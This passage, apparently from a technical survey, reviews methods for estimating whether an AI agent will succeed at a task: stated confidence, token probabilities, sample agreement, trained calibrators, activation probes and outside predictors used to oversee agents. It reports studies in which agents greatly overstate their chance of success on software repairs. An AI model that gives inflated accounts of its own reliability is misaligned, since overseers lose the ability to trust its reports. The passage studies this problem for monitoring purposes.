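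An older variant uses token probabilities instead of a number the model writes, so it requires access to those probabilities. In the 2022 study that introduced P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues had a model judge whether an answer was true and used the probability it gave to the word "True", a measure called P(True). Researchers still adapt this measure, but the study itself is now mainly of historical interest because its results on question answering are weak evidence of how well a current agent can judge a long task.

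An agent can also report its confidence as it works. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent gives a number from 0 to 100 with every action, meant to be the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. Whether the current step is correct is often unclear, because a booking agent might reasonably look up either the passenger or the flight first. If the agent omits the number, the software records 50%, so an operator would need to know that 50% on the screen could mean either an even chance or a missing report.

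*Critic Experience Bank* (2026) uses a separate model to score each proposed action before the agent carries it out. After the attempt, a model reviews it and labels each step as productive or unproductive, and the system retrieves these records when it scores similar actions later. The score estimates whether a single action will advance the task, which helps in deciding whether to block that action but doesn't give the probability that the whole attempt will succeed.

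Verbalized confidence works with any model and takes very little computation, but nothing in the method ties the stated number to how often the agent actually succeeds. Oh and colleagues add that an agent's growing record of messages and noisy tool results tends to inflate the number. Even so, Bouchard and Chauhan found that self-assessment was the best low-computation method in most of their settings.

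### Reading the token probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence. If an action has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.405. The product shrinks as actions get longer, so many methods use the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L), where L is the number of tokens. In this example, the geometric mean is 0.74. Another common summary is entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the tokens it could have written.

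An agent produces such a score at every turn, and the designer has to decide how to combine them. Bouchard and Chauhan tried the average, the lowest score, the first turn's score and the last turn's score. With Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support tasks, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.23 using the first turn and 0.73 using the average. With GPT-4o-mini on the same tasks, the first turn gave 0.61 and the average 0.38. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that successful attempts tended to score lower than failed ones. The datasets were small, with typical error margins of about 0.10 even where both outcomes were reasonably common, so the exact values are unreliable. Still, an operator couldn't safely choose a rule on one model and use it on another.

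A token probability measures only how likely the model was to write that text at that point. It falls when the agent has several good ways to proceed, and it can stay high when the agent fluently writes a mistake. Oh et al. list the first problem as open, because a low score at one step doesn't show whether the agent lacks knowledge or has several valid options.

According to Oh and colleagues, most frontier models do not consistently provide the token probabilities that these scores require.

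### A test on customer-service tasks

Oh and colleagues tested these two kinds of measure on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer by talking to them and using a company's tools. They averaged verbalized confidence, entropy, and negative log-likelihood (which rises as the agent's tokens become less probable) over the whole trajectory, then checked how well each average predicted the outcome.

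| Model and tasks | Success rate | AUROC, negative log-likelihood | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Verbalized confidence was the best measure for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks and the worst for Kimi-K2.5 on the same tasks. On retail tasks, all three measures performed close to chance for Kimi-K2.5. Kimi-K2.5's telecom figures are especially unreliable because it succeeded 96.5% of the time. If the researchers ran each of the 114 telecom tasks once, there were only four failures to detect. Rank correlations between the scores and the outcomes were statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 on telecom.

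Even the highest AUROC in the table, 0.685, leaves almost a third of the pairs in the wrong order. Newer models have since overtaken both of these, and they may do better or worse. The results show that a measure that works for one model may not work for another.

### Checking whether samples agree

Agreement methods sample the model several times and measure how similar the results are. If the agent chooses a different plan each time, an operator has a reason to look closer.

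Comparing the exact words would understate the agreement, because a model can express one decision in many ways. Semantic entropy addresses this. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, credit the idea to Kuhn and colleagues (2023). It works as follows:

1. Sample several replies to the same prompt.
2. Group the replies that have the same meaning.
3. Add up the model's probability for the replies in each group.
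4. Compute the entropy over the groups. It is zero when every reply means the same thing.

Suppose the booking agent produces ten possible next actions. Four are "change the flight to Friday", four are "move the booking to Friday" and two are "cancel the booking". Using counts in place of the model's probabilities, the entropy over the three wordings is 1.05. Grouping the two wordings that mean the same thing gives an 80–20 split and an entropy of 0.50, which better reflects the model's uncertainty about what to do.

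Whole trajectories are harder to compare. Bouchard and Chauhan recorded one reference run for each task and sampled three more with some randomness in the choice of tokens. They checked the agent's closing messages for contradictions, but they also compared actions, because a closing message is often only the agent's own account of what it did. One measure divides the number of kinds of action that appear in both of two runs by the number that appear in either. If the agent searched and booked in one run, and searched, booked and issued a refund in another, the score is 2/3. This measure ignores details, so moving a flight to Friday and moving it to Saturday count as the same action.

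Another measure uses a separate language model to judge whether the transcripts of two runs reached the same outcome. The confidence score is the share of extra runs that match the reference run. With three extra runs, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is too coarse for an operator to distinguish a 90% plan from a 98% one.

Agreement-based methods were often the strongest in these tests, and those that compared judged outcomes or sets of actions usually ranked highest. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods and also found agreement-based ones best overall. It tested them on trivia questions, maths problems and short programming exercises, so it supports using agreement with agents only indirectly.

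An agent that misreads the fare rules the same way in every run will agree with itself perfectly and still fail. A careful agent may get a low agreement score because the task has several good solutions. Measuring agreement also requires several full runs in an environment that can be reset. When that isn't possible, *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) uses an estimator that sees only one completed trajectory and cannot rerun the agent or interact with its environment. It can therefore be used with proprietary models and with agents whose actions change their environment.

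### Why step confidences can't simply be multiplied

One way to compute confidence in a plan is to score each step and multiply the scores. Twenty steps at 95% each give 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Like the earlier example with steps at 97%, this calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected.

Agents can often detect and repair their errors. When a command fails, for example, the agent can read the error message and try a different command. If an agent makes an error on 5% of its steps and repairs four out of five errors, 1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing a 20-step plan is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Step confidences don't include the repair rate, so a plan that usually fails can have the same scores as one that usually works.

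Using only the last step's confidence tends to err in the other direction, overstating the chance that the whole task succeeds. Zhang and colleagues consider a task in which the steps are independent and every one has to be right. The overall chance of success can't exceed that of the weakest step, so the last step's confidence is too high whenever that step is more certain than the weakest one. This can happen when an agent writes a clear summary of a failed search.

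*SAUP* (2024), which Zhao and colleagues published in 2025 as *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, tries to carry uncertainty forward from step to step, weighting each step's uncertainty by the agent's situation at that point. The version that learns these weights needs hand-labelled examples, which take time and money to produce and may not cover complex tasks. The method also relies on each step's uncertainty score being accurate.

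UProp divides the uncertainty at each step into two parts. Intrinsic uncertainty is what remains about the current decision once the earlier decisions are fixed. Extrinsic uncertainty is what the current decision inherits from them. In symbols, for decision yₜ and task x:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | earlier decisions, x) + I(yₜ ; earlier decisions | x)

H is entropy and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the earlier decisions reduces uncertainty about this one. Suppose the booking system has two passengers with the same name, and the agent is equally likely to open either record and then moves whichever flight it finds there. Once a record is open, the second step is certain, so an ordinary score for that step would show no uncertainty, even though the agent had an even chance of moving the wrong passenger's flight. UProp assigns the second step one bit of inherited uncertainty,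 the amount in a coin toss.

Measuring this directly would require exploring every branch the agent might take. Duan and colleagues approximate it:

1. At each step, sample several possible decisions.
2. Pick one at random, in proportion to its probability, and continue from there until the agent finishes.
3. Score each step's intrinsic uncertainty from its samples.
4. Estimate the inherited part from how far the unused samples at earlier steps lay from the decision that the agent followed.
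5. Add the parts, correct for the length of the run, and average over several runs.

The sum is better treated as a score for ranking attempts than as the entropy of the trajectory. In the example with two passengers, the true joint entropy is one bit because one coin toss settles both steps. Adding the inherited part counts that toss again, giving two bits before the length correction.

Duan and colleagues report AUROC gains of 2.3% to 11% over methods designed for single steps. They tested models including GPT-4.1-Nano, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 on operating-system tasks and on questions that required searching Wikipedia. To get those gains, an operator would have to sample repeatedly at every step. The derivation also assumes that the environment responds predictably to a given series of decisions, and a human customer may not.

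Oh and colleagues object more broadly to methods in which uncertainty only accumulates. An agent that asks "which Friday do you mean?" reduces its uncertainty, and a good estimate should reflect that. When they averaged token-based uncertainty separately for successful and failed attempts on τ²-bench, the two groups were hard to tell apart. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more steeply late in the failed runs than in the successful ones, so an operator who took the drop as a good sign would have been misled.

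### Learning from past trajectories

Most of the methods so far use a formula fixed in advance. Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, learns its formula from past attempts with known outcomes. It saves the logarithm of each token's probability in a run and converts the record into 48 numbers, called features, five of which are just counts of steps and tokens.

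| Family | Number of features | What they measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How confidence changes during the run | Confidence at the last step minus confidence at the first |
| Position | 14 | The state of the first and last steps | Average confidence at the last step |
| Stability | 10 | How uneven confidence is within steps, and how this varies | Average entropy over all steps |
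| Structure | 5 | The length and shape of the run | The number of steps |

A logistic model then combines the features into one probability:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b))

Each x is a feature, and each w is a weight that training fits to past outcomes. One version keeps all 48 features and discourages large weights, while a reduced version sets many weights to zero. The researchers preferred this simple model to a neural network because labelled trajectories are scarce, and the neural networks' results varied much more in their tests on a few hundred examples. Computing the features takes less than 10 milliseconds for a run of 2,000 tokens.

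The agents answered questions by writing Python code that could search the web and do calculations. The results below compare the reduced version with verbalized confidence on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and questions that challenge human experts (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE). The underlying model appears to have been GPT-4.1.

| Test | ECE, verbalized | ECE, HTC | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, HTC |
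|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the first two tests HTC improved both calibration and ranking. On HLE the calibration error almost vanished, while the ranking barely improved.

### Good calibration when almost everything fails

The HLE result is possible because the agent rarely succeeded. HTC's Brier score on this test was 0.090. If an agent succeeds on 10% of attempts, giving every attempt a confidence of 10% scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the success rate here was probably about one in ten. When success is that rare, a calibrator can remove most of the error by giving every attempt a low confidence.

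For example, in an invented batch of 400 attempts, the calibrator gives half of them a 15% chance of success, and 30 of those 200 succeed. It gives the rest a 5% chance, and 10 of those 200 succeed. Both success rates match the stated probabilities exactly, so ECE is zero. Of the 14,400 pairs of a success and a failure, 5,700 are in the right order and 7,000 are tied, which gives an AUROC of 0.64. The Brier score is 0.0875. These figures are close to HTC's, yet the operator learns only that every attempt will probably fail and that some are more likely to fail than others, since even the better group fails 85% of the time.

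Verbalized confidence ranked the HLE attempts almost as well as HTC, with an AUROC of 0.614, but the stated confidence levels were far too high. The version of HTC with all 48 features had an AUROC of 0.617, essentially no better than verbalized confidence. The reduced version, which kept about eight features on average, had an AUROC of 0.644 and an ECE of 0.031.

HTC's calibration advantage may also be partly due to the methods it was compared with. Zhang and colleagues corrected the token-probability scores with temperature scaling, which divides a forecast's log-odds by a constant. In its usual form, this can lower a 95% forecast towards 50% but never below it, which would explain why the corrected scores still had an ECE of about 0.43 on a test where the right forecast was near 10%. Platt scaling, which Kaddour and colleagues used, can lower a forecast below 50%. The comparison didn't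 include it, so verbalized confidence with Platt scaling might have been almost as well calibrated as HTC on this test.

The correctness labels are also somewhat uncertain. Gemini-2.5-Pro assigned them, and it agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time on a sample. If it misjudged 5% to 10% of answers on HLE, it could have made nearly as many mistakes as there were correct answers.

### Does a trained calibrator work on new tasks?

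A calibrator learns the success rate of its training tasks along with the signs of failure. Zhang and colleagues trained one on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and applied it to HLE. It ranked the new attempts about as well as a calibrator trained on HLE itself (AUROC 0.645), but its probabilities were far too high (ECE 0.504). Transfer between similar tasks went better. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, a calibrator trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070, slightly better than the 0.082 of one trained on HotpotQA.

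The researchers also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, whose 165 tasks often involve planning and several tools. Its ECE was better than that of the reduced calibrator trained on GAIA (0.118 compared with 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.647 compared with 0.686). An operator starting a new kind of task might use the general calibrator until there are enough local outcomes to train a replacement.

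When Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 attempts from the seven benchmarks, the full set of features reached an AUROC of 0.843, and the five structural features alone reached 0.783. Within single benchmarks, the full set scored lower, between 0.62 and 0.79. Some of the pooled score probably comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, which doesn't help an operator whose agent does one kind of work.

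The agent's model or behaviour may also change, for example after reinforcement learning, and *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) calls it an open question how reliably such signals carry over. HTC also needs the complete trajectory. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a version that works from partial runs could give early warnings, but they haven't developed one.

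### Reading the model's internal activations

Token probabilities come from the model's last computation before it chooses a token. Earlier layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations, which may contain information that the probabilities leave out. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested two ways of using activations to predict an agent's success. Both use the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer updates.

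Latent Trajectory Dynamics records the language model's activations at four points in an attempt: after the task description, the reasoning, the action and the feedback. It then computes how far and in what direction they changed between these points. A logistic model turns 28 such features into a probability.

The Action Representation Probe uses the activations more directly:

1. At the end of each action, before the environment carries it out, take the activations from the model's final layer.
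2. Leave out the command that submits the finished work, so that the probe can't learn from the wording of that command.
3. Average the activations over the remaining actions.
4. Compress the result, which may have thousands of numbers, to the 64 combinations that vary most across the training attempts.
5. Predict success from these with a logistic model, then apply Platt scaling.

The September 2026 study used three coding models on Linux commands (Bash), database queries (SQL) and short Python functions. Programs, rather than a language model, checked the results. The table gives AUROC, with HTC and calibrated token probability for comparison.

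| Task and model | Success rate | Token probability | HTC | Latent Trajectory Dynamics | Action Representation Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash, Qwen 14B | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Bash, Qwen 7B | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Bash, DeepSeek 6.7B | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| SQL, Qwen 14B | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| SQL, Qwen 7B | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
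| SQL, DeepSeek 6.7B | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| Python, Qwen 14B | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Python, Qwen 7B | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| Python, DeepSeek 6.7B | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The Action Representation Probe ranked attempts best in eight of the nine settings. The exception was DeepSeek on Bash, where it did worse than both HTC and Latent Trajectory Dynamics. There were only 200 Bash tasks, and DeepSeek solved fewer than a quarter of them, so this result may be partly noise. Latent Trajectory Dynamics beat HTC in five settings and lost in four, so there is only weak evidence that the movement of the activations adds much to the token probabilities.

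The probe's ECE was between 0.024 and 0.070. Calibrated token probability had a lower ECE in some settings but was useless for choosing among attempts. For DeepSeek on Python, its ECE was 0.002 and its AUROC was 0.520, about what assigning every attempt the base rate would produce.

These are the best ranking results among the methods described here, but the conditions were favourable. Each probe was tested on the kind of task it was trained on, and attempts lasted at most ten turns. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading agents, and a probe might do better or worse on a larger model. The comparison also left out verbalized confidence and agreement among samples, so it doesn't show whether the probe beats either method.

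Running the probe requires access to the model's internals, so an operator could not use it on most proprietary models unless the developer ran it. Mammen and colleagues calculate that the probe would add less than 0.05 milliseconds per reading and could flag a bad action before the agent carries it out. They did not test this; they computed every score by feeding saved transcripts back through the model after the attempts had ended, and the probe averaged activations over the whole attempt. A live version would have to work from the first few actions, when an override could still prevent the damage.

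## Does the agent look inward, or is it measured from outside?

An activation probe uses a separate classifier to turn numbers inside the agent's model into an estimate, and the agent reports nothing. If the booking agent itself gives an 80% chance of moving the flight correctly, it may have drawn on something in its own processing, or it may have guessed from the request that flight changes usually go well, as any reader of the request could.

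The terms "introspective" and "external" therefore don't specify who produces the estimate, what information it uses, or whether the agent has access to anything that an equally informed observer lacks. Researchers call such access privileged access.

| Measure | Who produces it | Information it uses | Does it rely on privileged access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the agent's own policy | The agent's software | The policy and a model of the task | No, anyone with copies of both could run the same simulations |
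| Verbalized confidence | The agent's language model | The task, the transcript and perhaps internal states | Possibly |
| Activation probe | A separate classifier | Activations and labelled past attempts | No, anyone with the activations and labels could build one |
| Separate reviewing model | Another language model | The task and the transcript | No |

The doughnut truck computes its own "self-confidence" in the sense that its software runs the simulations. But Israelsen and colleagues have an outside evaluator set the competency standard, and a dispatcher running a copy of the software would get the same index.

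### What a probe finds and what the model reports

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a probe with a model's own answers. They gave OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, nine numbered sentences and altered its activations while it processed one of them. Then they asked the model which sentence it was processing when the change was made. Early in training, the model was right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. A linear probe on the same activations was right 98.3% of the time. By the end of base training, the model's own accuracy had reached 89.6%.

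The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model was given no examples. The result still shows that a probe can find information that the model does not report. A probe could therefore predict failure even when the booking agent states 95% confidence.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model has self-knowledge. In an untrained network with random weights, the probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, well above chance. The trained model's reports also depended heavily on the test conditions. Altering the activations at a later layer cut its accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%.

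### How much can the task description explain?

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from an exam question alone whether Llama3-70B would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness.

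Those two figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, and a forecaster that always predicted success would have done about as well as either model. When the models could also read Llama's answers, Qwen judged their correctness more accurately than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects.

Xiao and colleagues found that a small model trained on past results could judge Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama itself could. They trained it on about 10,000 labelled answers from each of eight models, and its AUROC for Llama3-70B's answers was 0.265 higher than that of Llama's own confidence scores. The small model had learned which kinds of question and answer tend to go wrong, which an agent may have no way of knowing without a record of its past results.

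### Testing for privileged access

The usual test is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model with the same information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this test to sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random word choices are. One model generates a sentence and classifies its temperature as high or low, then a different model does the same classification from the same prompt and sentence. If the second model does equally well, the first may have based its answer only on how strange the sentence was.

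Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested predictions of behaviour. They asked models about hypothetical replies, such as what the second character of a reply would be, and compared the predictions with the replies the models actually gave. The models could not write out any reasoning first. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train model A to predict its own behaviour, using 30,000 examples.
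2. Train model B on the same number of examples of A's behaviour.
3. Ask both to predict A's behaviour on unfamiliar sets of questions.
4. Swap the roles, so that a difference in general ability can't explain an advantage in both directions.

| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's short replies | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
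| GPT-4o's short replies | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether hints or challenges would sway Llama 70B's answers | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's short replies did not close the gap, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of another model's replies. GPT-4o then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%, although it had received no examples of predictions about the new behaviour.

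*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to this kind of test because two models with different training may differ in ways that make each one's own habits easier for it to learn, even if neither looks inward. Swapping the roles rules out a difference in general ability but not this explanation. The changed-behaviour test partly answers the objection, because an outside model would be unlikely to anticipate the new habits from the training examples alone.

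Even if the models do introspect, the results provide little evidence about long plans. The models failed to predict properties of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by simulating its reply, which would work for one word but not for a page. A booking conversation is even longer and depends on what the passenger says. Predicting behaviour is also different from predicting success. The agent might foresee that it will choose Friday without knowing that the passenger meant Saturday.

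### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, directly changed a model's internal state to see whether its reports would change to match. He set four criteria for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred the state by reading its own output. The model must also have represented the state to itself in some way before describing it. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence on the last criterion.

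To plant a concept, he recorded the model's activations on, for example, text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on ordinary text. He then added the difference to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they almost never reported one when nothing had been added. A positive report was therefore strong evidence of a planted concept, but a negative report was only weak evidence that there was none.

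The low detection rate may partly reflect how developers train these models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa raised detection to as much as 95.5% with a small amount of extra training. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest a more modest interpretation, because an artificial change can leave a trace that a model could easily find without any general ability to inspect its own processing. Noticing a planted concept is also not the same as noticing that a plan will fail.

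Lindsey's third criterion also excludes some confidence estimates that an operator would value. A coding agent that lowers its confidence after seeing three failed tests in its transcript may be right to do so, but it isn't introspecting by this definition, because a reviewer could draw the same conclusion from the transcript.

### Evidence against a general advantage

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models could use their own records better than an outsider could. When the models read their measured history, their predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same histories, reached 0.28. It may just be a better analyst than many of the models it was assessing, but that wouldn't explain why the models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own history than from another model's.

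Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for private information in models' activations. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model reading the same question. On complete test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage.

The researchers suspected that similarities between the models were hiding a difference. Any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so signs that one would fail were often signs that the other would too. When the researchers looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in maths. A plausible explanation is that each model has memorised different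 facts, while hard maths problems are hard for all of them.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence in the other direction. It compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations from other models that had given the same answers. A model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. Some of this may come from access to written reasoning that the other model couldn't see, though the advantage also appeared in models that don't produce such reasoning.

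These experiments support the view that agents have limited privileged access, which varies with the task. None shows that an agent can forecast the success of a long plan better than an observer with the same information. Most used short questions and since-surpassed models, so later experiments could give different results.

### Why stated confidence can run high

A model may contain useful information that is not reflected in the percentage it writes. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced the source of inflated percentages in two small models with 3 billion parameters each. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced only that answer with the correct one and compared the model's activations for the two versions. They focused on cases where the model was more confident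 in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the inflation. In tests on two sets of questions, removing fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' internal preference for high ratings over low ones. Many of the same components appeared in both tests. These components responded to the answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was correct. This suggests that the ratings reflect a built-in tendency towards high numbers more than the model's actual uncertainty.

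The researchers then weakened these components while the model rated its confidence. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Version | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Components' output replaced with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Moderate adjustment | 0.063 | 0.146 |

Replacing the output gave the lowest ECE, but the moderate adjustment gave the better Brier score, probably because it preserved more of the information that separates right answers from wrong ones. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice exam questions. Similar components also appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model. None of these experiments involved an agent carrying out a plan.

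*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also finds that a model has information about whether its answers are right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. The entropy of the model's token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers much better than verbalized confidence did. The paper also summarises contrasting work, in which a model evaluated its answer while writing it, stored the result and retrieved it when asked for its confidence. The stored result contained information that the token probabilities lacked, so a stated percentage can reflect some self-evaluation and still be far too high.

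### Moving an external predictor to a new agent

An outside predictor avoids this bias, but it learns from particular agents and may be wrong about others. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested this with 4,989 recorded attempts by ten agents at 500 software repairs. Cao tested the predictor on each agent after training it on the other nine. The predictor read the task description, the agents' actions and the feedback they received, and predicted success or failure as soon as its confidence in either reached 95%.

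The predictor predicted success or failure for 2,822 attempts. When it predicted success, its average confidence was 96.6% and it was right 94.6% of the time. When it predicted failure, its average confidence was 96.1%, but it was right only 85.4% of the time. Nearly half of the wrong failure predictions involved one agent, Gemini 3 Pro, whose recorded attempts were all marked as successes. Cao excluded that agent from the main comparisons.

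The good average for success calls hid serious overconfidence in gpt-5-mini. Its average confidence was about 97%, but only 78% of its 235 success calls were right. An operator who trusted those calls would have accepted a bad repair more than one time in five.

Part of the problem was that agents succeed at different rates. Cao adjusted for this using each agent's actual results, which an operator wouldn't have in advance. The adjustment reduced the overall gap for failure calls from 10.6 to 4.2 points, but the largest errors for individual agents mostly remained.

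Cao also trained predictors on eight agents at a time and applied each one to the remaining two. After the same adjustment, the typical difference between the two agents' gaps was 1.8 points for predictions of success and 3.9 points for predictions of failure, below the 5-point threshold he had set in advance for a widespread problem. Two errors persisted through every check. The predictor was overconfident by about 14 points when it predicted success for gpt-5-mini, and by about 11 points when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6.

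Results on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, did not show whether the agents or the repair tasks caused these errors. The predictor's confidence there was never high enough to forecast success for gpt-5-mini. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicted failure 45 times with a gap of 6 points, but that was too few predictions to distinguish the gap from zero. Cao recommends checking such a predictor's calibration on every new agent before letting it stop that agent's work.

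### Choosing between them

| | Agent's stated confidence | Separate reviewing model | Trained probe or outcome predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text | Text | Activations for a probe, transcripts for a predictor like Cao's |
| Cost per attempt | One short question | A second model has to read the transcript | Very little |
| Main blind spot | The agent's own mistaken beliefs | Mistakes that both models make | Failures missing from the training record |
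| Labelled attempts | Only to check or correct it | Only to check or correct it | Needed before first use |
| Independent checking | Easy to compare with outcomes, hard to trace to a source | Another reviewer can examine the same evidence | Anyone with the tool can test it on new attempts |

Asking the agent for its confidence takes very little compute, works from the first day, and may draw on information that the transcript doesn't contain. For instance, the agent might have been unsure which fare rule applied and never written that down. But most tests have found little or no such privileged access, and the stated number may not reflect it even where it exists. If the useful signal is in the activations, an operator with access to them can read it more directly with a probe.

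A record of past results gave Xiao and colleagues' predictor a large advantage, which is an argument for measuring confidence from outside. Outside measurement also doesn't depend on the agent recognising its own mistakes. But a new operator may have no such record, and a reviewing model can make the same mistakes as the agent. Ashuach and colleagues' agreement rates don't measure shared mistakes directly, because they include many easy questions that both models got right, but they are a reason not to treat a second model's approval as independent confirmation.

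Building a predictor requires labelled attempts, but so does checking whether the agent's own percentages are accurate. A predictor can take thousands of them, while exposing a large error in the percentages takes far fewer. If the 97% confidence in gpt-5-mini's repairs had been accurate, about one in 30 repairs predicted to succeed would have failed. At the rate Cao observed, six or seven would have failed.

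## How well do agents forecast their own success?

In two studies of coding agents built on models from 2024 and 2025, the agents greatly overestimated how often they would succeed. Tests of newer models, published between May and November 2026, mostly show the same overconfidence, although one model tended to underrate its work.

### Forecasts of software repairs

Kaddour and colleagues took their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of demanding software repairs. The average repair changes 107 lines of code across four files, and a repair counts as successful if it passes automated tests. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after reading the finished repair. The estimating agent had read-only access and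 couldn't see test results, so one that could test the repair might estimate more accurately.

| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

With 100 tasks, luck could easily move a success rate by five points, but it can't explain the 34- to 55-point gaps between the forecasts made after completion and the actual success rates. The agents also erred mostly toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts were at or above 70%, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts were below 30%.

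The forecasts made after completion had Brier scores of 0.40 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.36 for Claude Opus 4.5. Forecasting each model's actual success rate for every attempt would have scored much better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The forecasts made after completion also did little to separate good repairs from bad ones. The table gives AUROC, with 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

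| Model | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models ranked attempts slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had more information afterward. This may be chance, since the intervals overlap so much. If early and late forecasts were equally good, three independent comparisons would all favour the early ones about one time in eight, and these comparisons weren't fully independent because they used the same tasks.

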